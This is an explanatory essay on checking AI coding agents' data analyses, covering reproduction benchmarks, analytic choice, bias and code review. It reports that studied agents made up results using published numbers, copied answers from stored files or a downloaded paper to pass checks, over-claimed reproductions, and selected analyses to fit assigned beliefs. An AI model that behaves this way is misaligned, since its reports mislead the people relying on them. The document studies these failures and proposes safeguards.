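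In a third version, the agents had the paper and a prompt that encouraged them to try other defensible methods and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex recognised the missing data in only 60% of its 30 attempts and Claude Code in 70%, and both sometimes made up plausible results using numbers from the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues compare Claude Code's 70% with its original 100%, but its rate had already fallen to 63.3% when it had the paper without this prompt. The prompt therefore seems to have made only Codex worse, though ten tasks are too few to be sure.

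The same prompt raised Codex's overall score to 74.1%, mainly because Codex then almost never gave up. Persistence helps when an answer exists, but when the data are missing, a persistent agent is more likely to make up an answer. A journal that uses an agent to check papers needs it to report failures, so asking it to "confirm" the published results is a bad idea.

An agent that independently checks a result should get the data, the code and a description of the result, but not the result itself. Ordinary software can then compare the agent's number with the published one. Baek and Pradel's agent, Artisan, works roughly this way. It receives the paper's table with every digit in the results replaced by a question mark, and it must deliver a script that fills in the table. The script must run without the agent, so a reader can check how it gets each number.

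Artisan produced acceptable scripts for 44 of 60 tables, while a simpler agent using the same model managed 14. Agents could still cheat when the digits were hidden. With a separate language model examining each script's method, two of the 60 scripts just copied the results. When the researchers switched that model off, 21 did. Agents found the numbers in stored output files, in the PDF of the paper and in old notebooks, and one downloaded the paper from the internet. In a separate test, the examining model missed three of 30 copying scripts.

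Artisan has another weakness as a checker. It shows the agent which numbers don't match and lets it try again, so if the published table is wrong, a correct script will fail and the agent will have a reason to change it. The researchers mostly avoided this in their test by using corrected tables where they knew of an error, but a new paper has no corrected table to use.

### When the code is missing or the work is harder

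The high scores in social science depend on having working code. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had four agents try to reproduce one main result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. When a paper came with its code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. When the agents had to train the model themselves, the best score was 27%, and when they also had to write the code, it was 15%. Because of the cost, the researchers didn't test Claude, GPT or Gemini models, which might have done better.

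The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 successful reproductions, but an audit of their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent, claimed only 19, but the audit confirmed 27. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent's main fault was writing the method from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

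Some failures may not be the agents' fault. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the paper's method but got a result outside the allowed range. Different random seeds, different hardware or a mistake in the paper could explain this. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell which, because nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 85 claims, many of which required specialised simulations. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of them. The other four nearly always failed when they had to work out the procedure from the paper's text. The five agents succeeded on 37% to 71% of the claims when they had the study's own code, data or trained models.

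For some claims, the agents received the finished simulation output and only had to analyse it, but they still succeeded just 36% to 45% of the time. In another case, an agent's result matched the published number almost exactly, but the agent had calculated it from a different part of the data. A checker who compared only the two numbers would have counted this as a success.

### Testing a finding on new data

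A reproduction uses the original data, while a replication applies the same method to new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 social science studies that human researchers had already tried to replicate. The original finding had replicated in 20 and failed to replicate in 19.

The agents were good at running the analysis but poor at finding new data. Suitable data were available online for 19 of the studies, but no agent found everything it needed for more than three of them. The researchers therefore supplied the data for the later steps. GPT-5 then reached the same conclusion as the human researchers in 30 of the 39 studies, whereas always guessing that the finding would hold up would have been right in 20. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search better.

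A finding can pass both kinds of test and still be wrong. If the shop's pipeline still added refunds to revenue, October's report would be reproducible and November's records might replicate it, but both numbers would be too high. A correct result can also fail to replicate. If customers spend more in December because they are buying presents, January's records will give a different average even though December's report was right.

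### What a re-run leaves to argument

Whether a re-run exposes a mistake depends on where the published number came from. One of the faulty scripts that Baek and Pradel found counted changed lines of code but left a term out of a sum. The published table was right, so the script's output didn't match it. If the table's number had come from the faulty script, the two would have matched and a re-run would not have revealed the mistake.

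The economics paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported average growth of −0.1% a year in advanced economies whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce this result from public data, so he asked for their spreadsheet. Recalculating the spreadsheet would have given −0.1% every time. But when Herndon read the formulas, he found that one stopped five rows early and left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff agreed that this was a mistake.

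Herndon and his colleagues Michael Ash and Robert Pollin calculated that average growth was really 2.2%, but the formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from decisions about which years to include and how to weight them. Britain had 19 years of high debt, with average growth of 2.4%. The analysis included only one such year for New Zealand, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country the same weight:

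```
Equal weight per country: (2.4 − 7.6) / 2        = −2.6%
Equal weight per year:    (19 × 2.4 − 7.6) / 20  =  1.9%
```

Counting countries equally gives one bad year in New Zealand as much weight as 19 years in Britain. Counting years equally avoids this, but it treats Britain's 19 years as independent evidence, although growth in one year is related to growth in the next. The analysis also left out New Zealand's high-debt years from 1946 to 1949. Including them raises the country's average growth from −7.6% to 2.6%, and the choice of weights then hardly matters for these two countries.

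Anyone who saw the formula could agree that rows were missing, but Reinhart and Rogoff continued to defend their choice of weights. A scripted pipeline makes it easy to calculate the average under each weighting and see how much the result changes, but economists still have to argue about which average is right for the question.

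## What if the code is right but the analysis was chosen to fit?

The argument over how to weight Britain and New Zealand was about an analytic choice, a decision among defensible ways to analyse the same data. Most analyses involve many such choices, and analysts who make them after seeing the results can pick the ones that give an answer they like. The final program can still be correct and reproduce every number when re-run, because the selection happened before it was written.

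### How choices multiply

Suppose the shop manager asks whether a discount made customers spend more. Four customers with the discount spent 80, 100, 120 and 500, and four without it spent 100, 110, 130 and 140. The customer who spent 500 is a restaurant that buys in bulk. The agent can compare means or medians, and it can keep the restaurant or leave it out.

| Spending with the discount | Mean | Median |
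|---|---|---|
| Restaurant kept | 80 more | 10 less |
| Restaurant left out | 20 less | 20 less |

An analyst could defend any of the four comparisons. As with average spending, the choice between mean and median depends on what the manager wants to know. Whether to include the restaurant depends on whether she plans to offer the discount to businesses. But if the agent hands over only the program that prints 80, she won't know that the other three comparisons support the opposite conclusion.

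Ten yes-or-no decisions about how to analyze a dataset give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible analyses. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this range of choices the garden of forking paths. It matters for significance tests, which report a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. When there is no real effect, one test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 5%.

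Human researchers also make different choices when nobody is trying to cheat. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine didn't. In a 2022 study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that when 164 teams tested six hypotheses about financial markets, the spread between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

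Researchers disagree about how much the analysts' beliefs influenced these results. Bertran and colleagues say the soccer and immigration studies found only a weak link. But a 2026 re-analysis of the immigration data, by George Borjas and Nate Breznau, found that teams opposed to immigration tended to report that it reduces support for welfare, while teams in favour tended to report the opposite.

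### The same data and a different belief

Experimenters can easily assign political beliefs to agents at random, which is impossible with human researchers. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Code agents the immigration data and three other datasets: coffee and health; social media and teenagers' mental health; and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief, and 20 received one stating the opposite. All 40 had the same data, question, AI model and budget, and the same instructions to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

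On all four questions, the agents' results leaned towards the belief they had received. In the immigration study, human teams and agents estimated how much welfare support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants. Human teams on opposite sides differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and the agents differed by 2.0, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. But the agents' disagreement looked much more certain, because their gap was 5.7 standard errors, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

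Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points. That was less than half the gap with the real data, so patterns in the real data probably added to the disagreement.

Most of the reports looked sound. An AI reviewer built on another company's model passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the results above come only from reports that passed. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then rated 40 of the reports, three per report, without knowing an AI had written them. At least two of the three reviewers found no major error in 31 of those 40 reports (78%).

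These pass rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Another agent had already checked each program and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. The reviewers then saw only a summary of the method, not the code, and they agreed with each other only modestly. But readers of a journal article see about as much detail about the method, and neither the human nor the AI reviewers could see the 99 models that each agent had left out.

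### Exploring and selecting

The software logged every model, so Miao and colleagues could trace how the gap between agents with opposing beliefs arose. In the first round, these agents got nearly identical results. The gap then widened through exploration, as agents used each round's results to decide what to try next. It widened further through selection, because the model an agent chose to report fitted its belief better than the average model from its last round did. If the gap were 0 in the first round, 5 in the tenth and 8 in the final reports, exploration would account for 5 and selection for 3.

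The agents' notes show how two agents can respond differently to the same result. Both ran a simple analysis and found that more immigration was associated with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. That is a respectable reason to continue. Across all the agents' models, however, this adjustment made a positive result slightly less likely, so the agent hadn't simply picked a method that favoured its side. Its belief seems instead to have affected whether it kept looking after seeing a result.

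Some choices did favour one side. Analysts can measure immigration as a stock (the immigrants already living in a country) or a flow (those arriving). Models using flows tended to give positive results and models using stocks negative ones, and the pro-immigration agents used flows more often. Given one positive and one negative result, software that saw only the choices behind each model, its sample size and its number of countries could tell which was positive 92% of the time.

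### When a belief changed little

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found that a stated belief had much less effect. They used the same immigration question with newer models, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy changed some of their methods but not their average estimates. The researchers also tried explicitly telling the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs out of 20 concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

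| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The instruction changed nearly all of Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the prompt had almost no effect.

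Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Only eight did under the instruction to select. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. At most 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. An agent told to find support can write a rule that is easy to satisfy, or depart from the rule later.

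Bertran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the soccer data. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference to the verdicts. But the share of supportive verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told to be sceptical and agents pushed hard to find support. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to seek support, compared with less than a quarter of the rest. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

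These findings don't rule out a real effect of belief in the forking-paths study, because the experiments measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, had each agent produce 100 models and looked at the one it chose. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with no belief and averaged all the models in each run, which would hide any bias in choosing a single result. The two studies also used different models.

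Agents can also be cautious. None of the Codex runs told to select supporting results relaxed the threshold for significance. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents data from a well-known minimum-wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis whether or not it looked favourable. But caution in an agent's notes doesn't guarantee an unbiased choice. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

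### Agreement by imitation

Agents disagree even when nobody tells them what to believe. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. When asked whether trading volume had grown, agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both results can be true if the share price rises. If 100 shares trade at 200 dollars one year and 90 trade at 300 dollars the next, share volume falls by 10% while dollar volume rises by 35%. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between agents on that question.

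The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents. In response, 42% changed their measure, but the results moved in both directions, so their spread stayed almost the same.

Next, the agents read the five top-rated reports. Among agents whose measures converged, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%, mostly because they copied. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. A manager who saw only the final reports on some of the other hypotheses might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

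### Fixing the analysis in advance

The oldest remedy is to choose the analysis before seeing the results and record the choice, which researchers call preregistration. The manager could write down that she will compare mean spending, include business customers, and extend the discount if the difference is at least 20. She would date the plan and give someone else a copy. The agent would then run that analysis and label any other analysis exploratory.

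Preregistration works only if the plan is precise and nobody has already tried the analysis. The second condition is hard to check when the data existed before the plan. Each 100-model run by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone could do several runs, pick a favourite analysis and then "preregister" it. The plan should also come from someone with no reason to prefer an answer, since Claude Code's own rules gave little protection once it was prompted to find support for one.

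A fixed plan can also be a bad one if it was written before anyone noticed a flaw in the data. An alternative is to hold back half of the data, as modellers do when they test a calibrated simulation. The agent explores the first half freely and then tests its chosen analysis once on the second half, but this leaves less data for the test. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that both methods restrict the open-ended exploration that makes agents useful.

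### Running the whole multiverse

An agent can run every defensible combination of analysis choices and report all the results, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. The shop's table of four comparisons is a tiny one. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published studies. One agent first reproduces the original result. A second lists the choices the study's authors could have made differently, and a third judges which options are valid before anyone has seen an estimate. A fourth runs the combinations, and a fifth reviews the fourth's code.

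They applied the system to ten studies from a management journal, at a median cost of 56 dollars each. It reproduced every original estimate. The share of alternative analyses that kept both the direction and the significance of the published result ranged from zero in two studies to 78% for one outcome in another. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used a different one, so a reader knows that the definition is the choice to argue about.

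The percentages depend on which options the agents proposed and accepted. In three studies, the judging agent rated the authors' own headline choice invalid, and an expert might disagree with those ratings. The count also treats near-duplicates as separate options and omits any option that no agent thought of. A majority doesn't settle the question either. Three of the shop's four comparisons go against the discount, but the manager needs the fourth if she wants to know about revenue from all her customers.

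### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a single number, the m-value, for how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data. A p-value imagines new data with the analysis fixed, while an m-value imagines new analyses with the data fixed. If t is the reported result, then:

```
m = 2 × the smaller of:
      share of analyses with a result ≤ t
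      share of analyses with a result ≥ t
```

If 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. In the shop's multiverse, the rise of 80 is the highest of four results, so m is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. With only four analyses, even the most extreme result can't have a low m-value.

To collect enough analyses, the researchers ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts, and kept every model the agents tried except those that failed an AI review. This left 4,392 models, at a cost of about 100 dollars. The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If the human analyses had been typical of the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value that low, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

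Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. But the m-value assumes that the agents' analyses represent the defensible ones, and human results would also look extreme if people used good methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never produced. In the stock-market study, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had used, though the wording of the task may have encouraged this. Alizadeh and colleagues compared about 857,000 pairs of models from different groups (the human teams and the two agents) and found no pair that matched on all 174 recorded decisions. An exact match is a strict test, but even the closest pairs of human and agent models shared only about three quarters of their choices.

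How typical a result looks also depends on the prompts. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding an "extremely anti-immigration" agent would make strongly negative results look more typical, even though neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. They also report that the newest models seem to resist this kind of prompting, which would make it harder to get a wide range of analyses by varying the stated belief. An analysis may also be unusual because its author was the only one to deal with a real flaw in the data.

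### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether the agent tends to choose this analysis because its result looks good. They can test this because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Their procedure, selective replay, has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, p.
2. Software draws many random subsamples of the data, runs the agent's finished program on each, and sorts them into favourable ones, where the p-value is p or lower, and the rest.
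3. Fresh agents with the original prompt analyse some subsamples from each group. The software records how often they choose the same analysis, as a share a1 of the favourable subsamples and a share a0 of the others.
4. A formula corrects the p-value:

```
corrected p = p × a1 / (p × a1 + (1 − p) × a0)
```

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.04, and fresh agents choose the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is (0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.2), or about 0.11, which is no longer significant. If the fresh agents choose that analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value stays at 0.04.

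The researchers simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Without the correction, Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, whereas a test fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time. The prompt encourages agents to search for a significant result, but a busy manager might ask for much the same thing. The correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5% in the simulations.

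Selective replay doesn't need a representative collection of analyses, but it makes other assumptions. The agent's code must be correct, and its description of the analysis must be accurate. The people or other units in the data must be independent, which rules out most time series. The agent must behave roughly the same on a small subsample as on the full data, which may not happen if an effect visible among 2,000 people disappears among 200. It must also choose the same analysis often enough to count, which is unlikely with an open-ended prompt like "find me something interesting".

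The prompt must also be fixed before anyone sees the data. If the manager asks the question in five ways and keeps the answer she likes, replaying the last prompt won't reveal that she chose among them. The method also doesn't test habits that stay the same whatever the results. If an agent always fits a trend line, its p-value would be unchanged, even if another reasonable method gave the opposite answer.

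### A log of every attempt

A program that runs is weak evidence of how someone chose the analysis. A complete log of the attempts is better evidence. It should contain every prompt, every fitted model and its result, the reason for each change of direction, and any decision rule with the time it was written. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose their prompts along with their code and data. Without the prompts, readers could miss an instruction like one the team used, which told the agent to seek support for the hypothesis and not to mention this in the report.

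As with tool receipts, the software that runs the agent should write the log, and the log should cover the whole project. If someone runs ten sessions and hands over the log of only one, numbered and signed records would show that the others are missing. Even a complete log can miss some selection, because someone who already knows that flows tend to favour one conclusion and stocks the other can pick the measure that favours the conclusion they want on the first attempt.

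The shop's log would be short. If it shows that the agent tried all four comparisons and reported the only one that favoured the discount, the manager can ask why.

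## Is the program easier to check than the answer?

The shop's log has four entries and its program has about ten lines, so the manager could read both in a few minutes. An agent working on a full study can write thousands of lines in an afternoon, and checking them all might take a person longer than doing the analysis herself.

### When code saves the checker work

Some answers, like a solved sudoku, are easy to check without any code. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) connect this idea to earlier work on "certifying algorithms", which return evidence with each answer. If the answer is that 391 isn't prime, the evidence could be that it equals 17 × 23.

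A median of 140 comes with no such evidence. To check it, the manager has to redo the calculation or look at how the program got it. A program helps most if it is short, quick to run and about something she knows. It helps less as it gets longer and its assumptions are spread across more of the code.

| | Single query | Notebook | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | A few lines to a page | Up to hundreds of lines | Hundreds or thousands of lines |
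| Where the assumptions are | In the tables, filters and formula | Across many steps, which the author may have run out of order | In rules, settings and library code |
| Cost of one run | Usually seconds | Minutes or hours | Minutes to days, with repeats if it uses random numbers |
| What stays hard to judge | Whether the question meant this | Whether an early step distorted a later one | Whether the rules together behave like the real system |

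A query is easy to read partly because it is declarative, meaning it specifies which data the user wants and the database works out how to get them. But a readable query can still answer the wrong question. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), two database engineers judged that the question was underspecified in 31 of 153 cases. Reading the query more carefully could not settle those cases. The main open question in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) is whether users notice when an AI-written query is wrong without any obvious sign.

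Unfamiliar code makes checking harder. Analysts in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) had to understand sums, averages and counts to follow how an AI had grouped the data. A reader who doesn't know a library may have to guess what its functions do from their names. According to *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), AI reviewers also guess from names and are sometimes wrong.

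### How many errors do people find?

People make few errors per line but are bad at finding them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average error rate of 3.9% per cell across 14 laboratory studies of people building spreadsheets. If errors are independent, a chain of 100 cells has a 98% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰).

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors. Panko estimates that people inspecting program code by themselves find 20% to 40%, while *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives 40% to 60%. On either estimate, a careful reader working alone misses a large share of the errors.

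Some errors are much harder to find than others, which the averages don't show. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Three of the errors were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 69% of the slips in carrying out a plan but only 48% of the mistakes in the plan itself. Two programs designed to inspect spreadsheets were almost useless.

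These studies cover errors made by people. A language model rarely mistypes a cell reference, so a larger share of its errors may be the kinds that are hardest for people to detect.

Experience doesn't seem to help much. In a 1993 experiment described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones. Groups do better, finding 70–80% of the errors in code, according to *Thinking is Bad*. If three people each independently found half the errors, they would find 87.5% between them. Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict this shortfall, since an error that one reader misses is often hard for the others to find too.

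### Checking an analysis without reading the code

Many people who rely on AI-written analyses can't read code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals AI-written analyses of eight business questions. For each analysis, participants saw a plain-language explanation that the researchers had checked against the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

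The participants still missed many serious flaws. One task was to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although spotting this takes marketing knowledge and no statistics. Like the spreadsheet inspectors, they were better at finding wrong steps than at noticing that a step was missing.

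Experts can do worse with AI help than without it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science study, find coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead.

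Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and AI-assisted teams 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the teams without AI found more major coding errors. An earlier paper on the same trial, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reports a difference of 0.7 errors per team. Teams led by ChatGPT did worst on both tasks.

The trial took place in 2024, and agents have since become much better at reproducing results. They may also be better at finding errors, but one likely cause of the human teams' advantage doesn't depend on the model. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from an AI's review. They accepted 89% of the issues the AI raised, but concentrated on the lines it had flagged and could overlook problems elsewhere. Starting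 from the AI's review saved no time, because they had to check its comments.

### When the code arrives faster than people can read it

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. The company would measure output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

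By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

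The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Because there were more reviewers, people were probably examining more code in total, but it was a shrinking share of what the company shipped.

The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice an error before undoing or fixing it, so these measures would miss most silent errors. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and its output may have grown more than most companies' would.

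AI review isn't an equivalent replacement for human review. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

### What AI reviewers catch by reading

One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows why reading a change may not be enough. A setting in Django should accept only `True` or `False`, and an agent added a check much like this:

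```
if value not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError("expected True or False")
```

Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so this code still lets the number 1 through, even though it looks right. Running the code with 1 would expose the problem immediately.

A small Llama model that reviewed only the agent's changes accepted all nine patches that left out required behaviour. GPT-4.1 did better but caught only 27% of the faulty patches. Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewer an organised summary of the requirements and of what might be missing, without checking any of it. With this summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. Guo and colleagues note that critic models from 2022 and 2024 similarly caught more bugs but often nitpicked.

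Reading code works well for finding familiar bugs. In small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026), Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. But reviewers often missed code that broke the conventions of a particular field. One program allowed a certain kind of medical code as a patient's main diagnosis, which the coding guidelines forbid. Four AI reviewers checked the program five times each, and none noticed the error.

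In another program, someone had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude called the swapped values the official rule in all five runs, while Gemini caught the error every time. A different model can therefore help if it happens to have learned the rule. Tests based on the correct conventions caught every bug, but the comparison was unfair because their author knew where the bugs were.

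A second model can also break correct code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and rewrite each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude's reviews raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's reviews lowered Claude's pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%, fixing three solutions and breaking 13. Claude's reviews of its own solutions left the total unchanged. The best pairing did worse than having Claude write the program alone, which cost about half as much.

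### What they gain by running the code

When Guo and colleagues gave the six reviewing models the results of the official tests, five of them caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer good ones. Two judged all 122 patches correctly. Providing the test results was close to giving the models the answer, because the same tests determined which patches counted as correct, and Guo and colleagues present it as an upper limit.

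In practice, someone has to write the tests. Guo and colleagues had a model generate them and kept only those that failed on the original code, since a test for missing behaviour should fail before the repair. With these tests and some automatic error checks, the system caught 76% of GPT-5.4's faulty patches but also rejected 66% of its acceptable ones. Most of the false rejections came from cases the automatic checks had left to the AI reviewer.

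In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) let three newer models read the whole project and run their own tests. The models reviewed 90 Django patches, 55 of them wrong, at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
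|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | $0.01 |

Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at any setting, so its rejections were worth taking seriously, but its approvals were less informative. If one patch in six is wrong, 83% are right without any review, and 91% of those Opus accepts at medium effort are right. Repeating the reviews wouldn't have helped, because none of its verdicts changed when it redid 20 of them at high effort.

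These numbers may understate how well the models did. All the patches had passed the usual tests, and a model that reviewed the stricter tests judged that 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong had failed over something the bug report may not have required. Without those 32, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically clear. Shen and colleagues work on a tool that uses AI reviewers to approve code, so they had little reason to make the reviewers look bad.

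Opus also accepted a higher share of wrong patches in reviews where its memory of the official repair seemed decisive (71%) than in the rest (46%), though harder patches could explain the difference.

### Directing attention to the doubtful steps

If nobody can read everything, the agent can at least show a checker where to look. One way is to turn each assumption into a named setting that the program uses. For the corrected shop program, these could be:

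```
REFUNDS = "subtract"         # or "add"
AVERAGE = "median"           # or "mean"
ADDRESSES = "latest only"    # or "all"
```

This list is less likely to drift away from the code than a written summary, because changing a setting changes what the program does. The agent can then do sensitivity runs, which change one assumption at a time to see how far the answer moves:

| Change | Average spend |
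|---|---|
| None | 140 |
| Add refunds | 260 |
| Use the mean | 180 |
| Keep old addresses | 140 |

The refund matters most, so the manager should check how the shop records refunds before she worries about addresses. An assumption is worth checking if it is doubtful and has a large effect on the answer. If she already knows that the shop records refunds as positive numbers, she should look at the choice of average instead.

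The answer in the last row could have stayed at 140 because old addresses don't affect the median, or because the program ignores the setting, as the loan simulator ignored how long applicants took. Printing the number of rows would show which. Assumptions can also interact. If the program uses the mean, keeping old addresses raises the answer from 180 to 280, and changing one setting at a time would miss this.

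Trying every combination, as in a multiverse analysis, would reveal this, and for the shop it takes only eight runs. But for a simulation that needs 100 one-hour runs per version, even changing 20 assumptions one at a time would take 2,000 hours of computing. Neither method can test an assumption that nobody listed.

A small language for one subject can also make a program easier to read. A shop analyst might write "spend = orders minus refunds; report the median", and ordinary software would translate this into code. The manager could check what the analyst wrote without knowing Python, and developers could test the translator once for all users. But the manager would have to trust the translator, and the language might not be able to express what she needs, just as the specifications for queues couldn't describe work schedules.

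Alternatively, the program can describe each filter in words and print how many rows it removed, much as the shop's revenue sentence included the number of orders used. A filter that removes nearly every row is often a mistake too.

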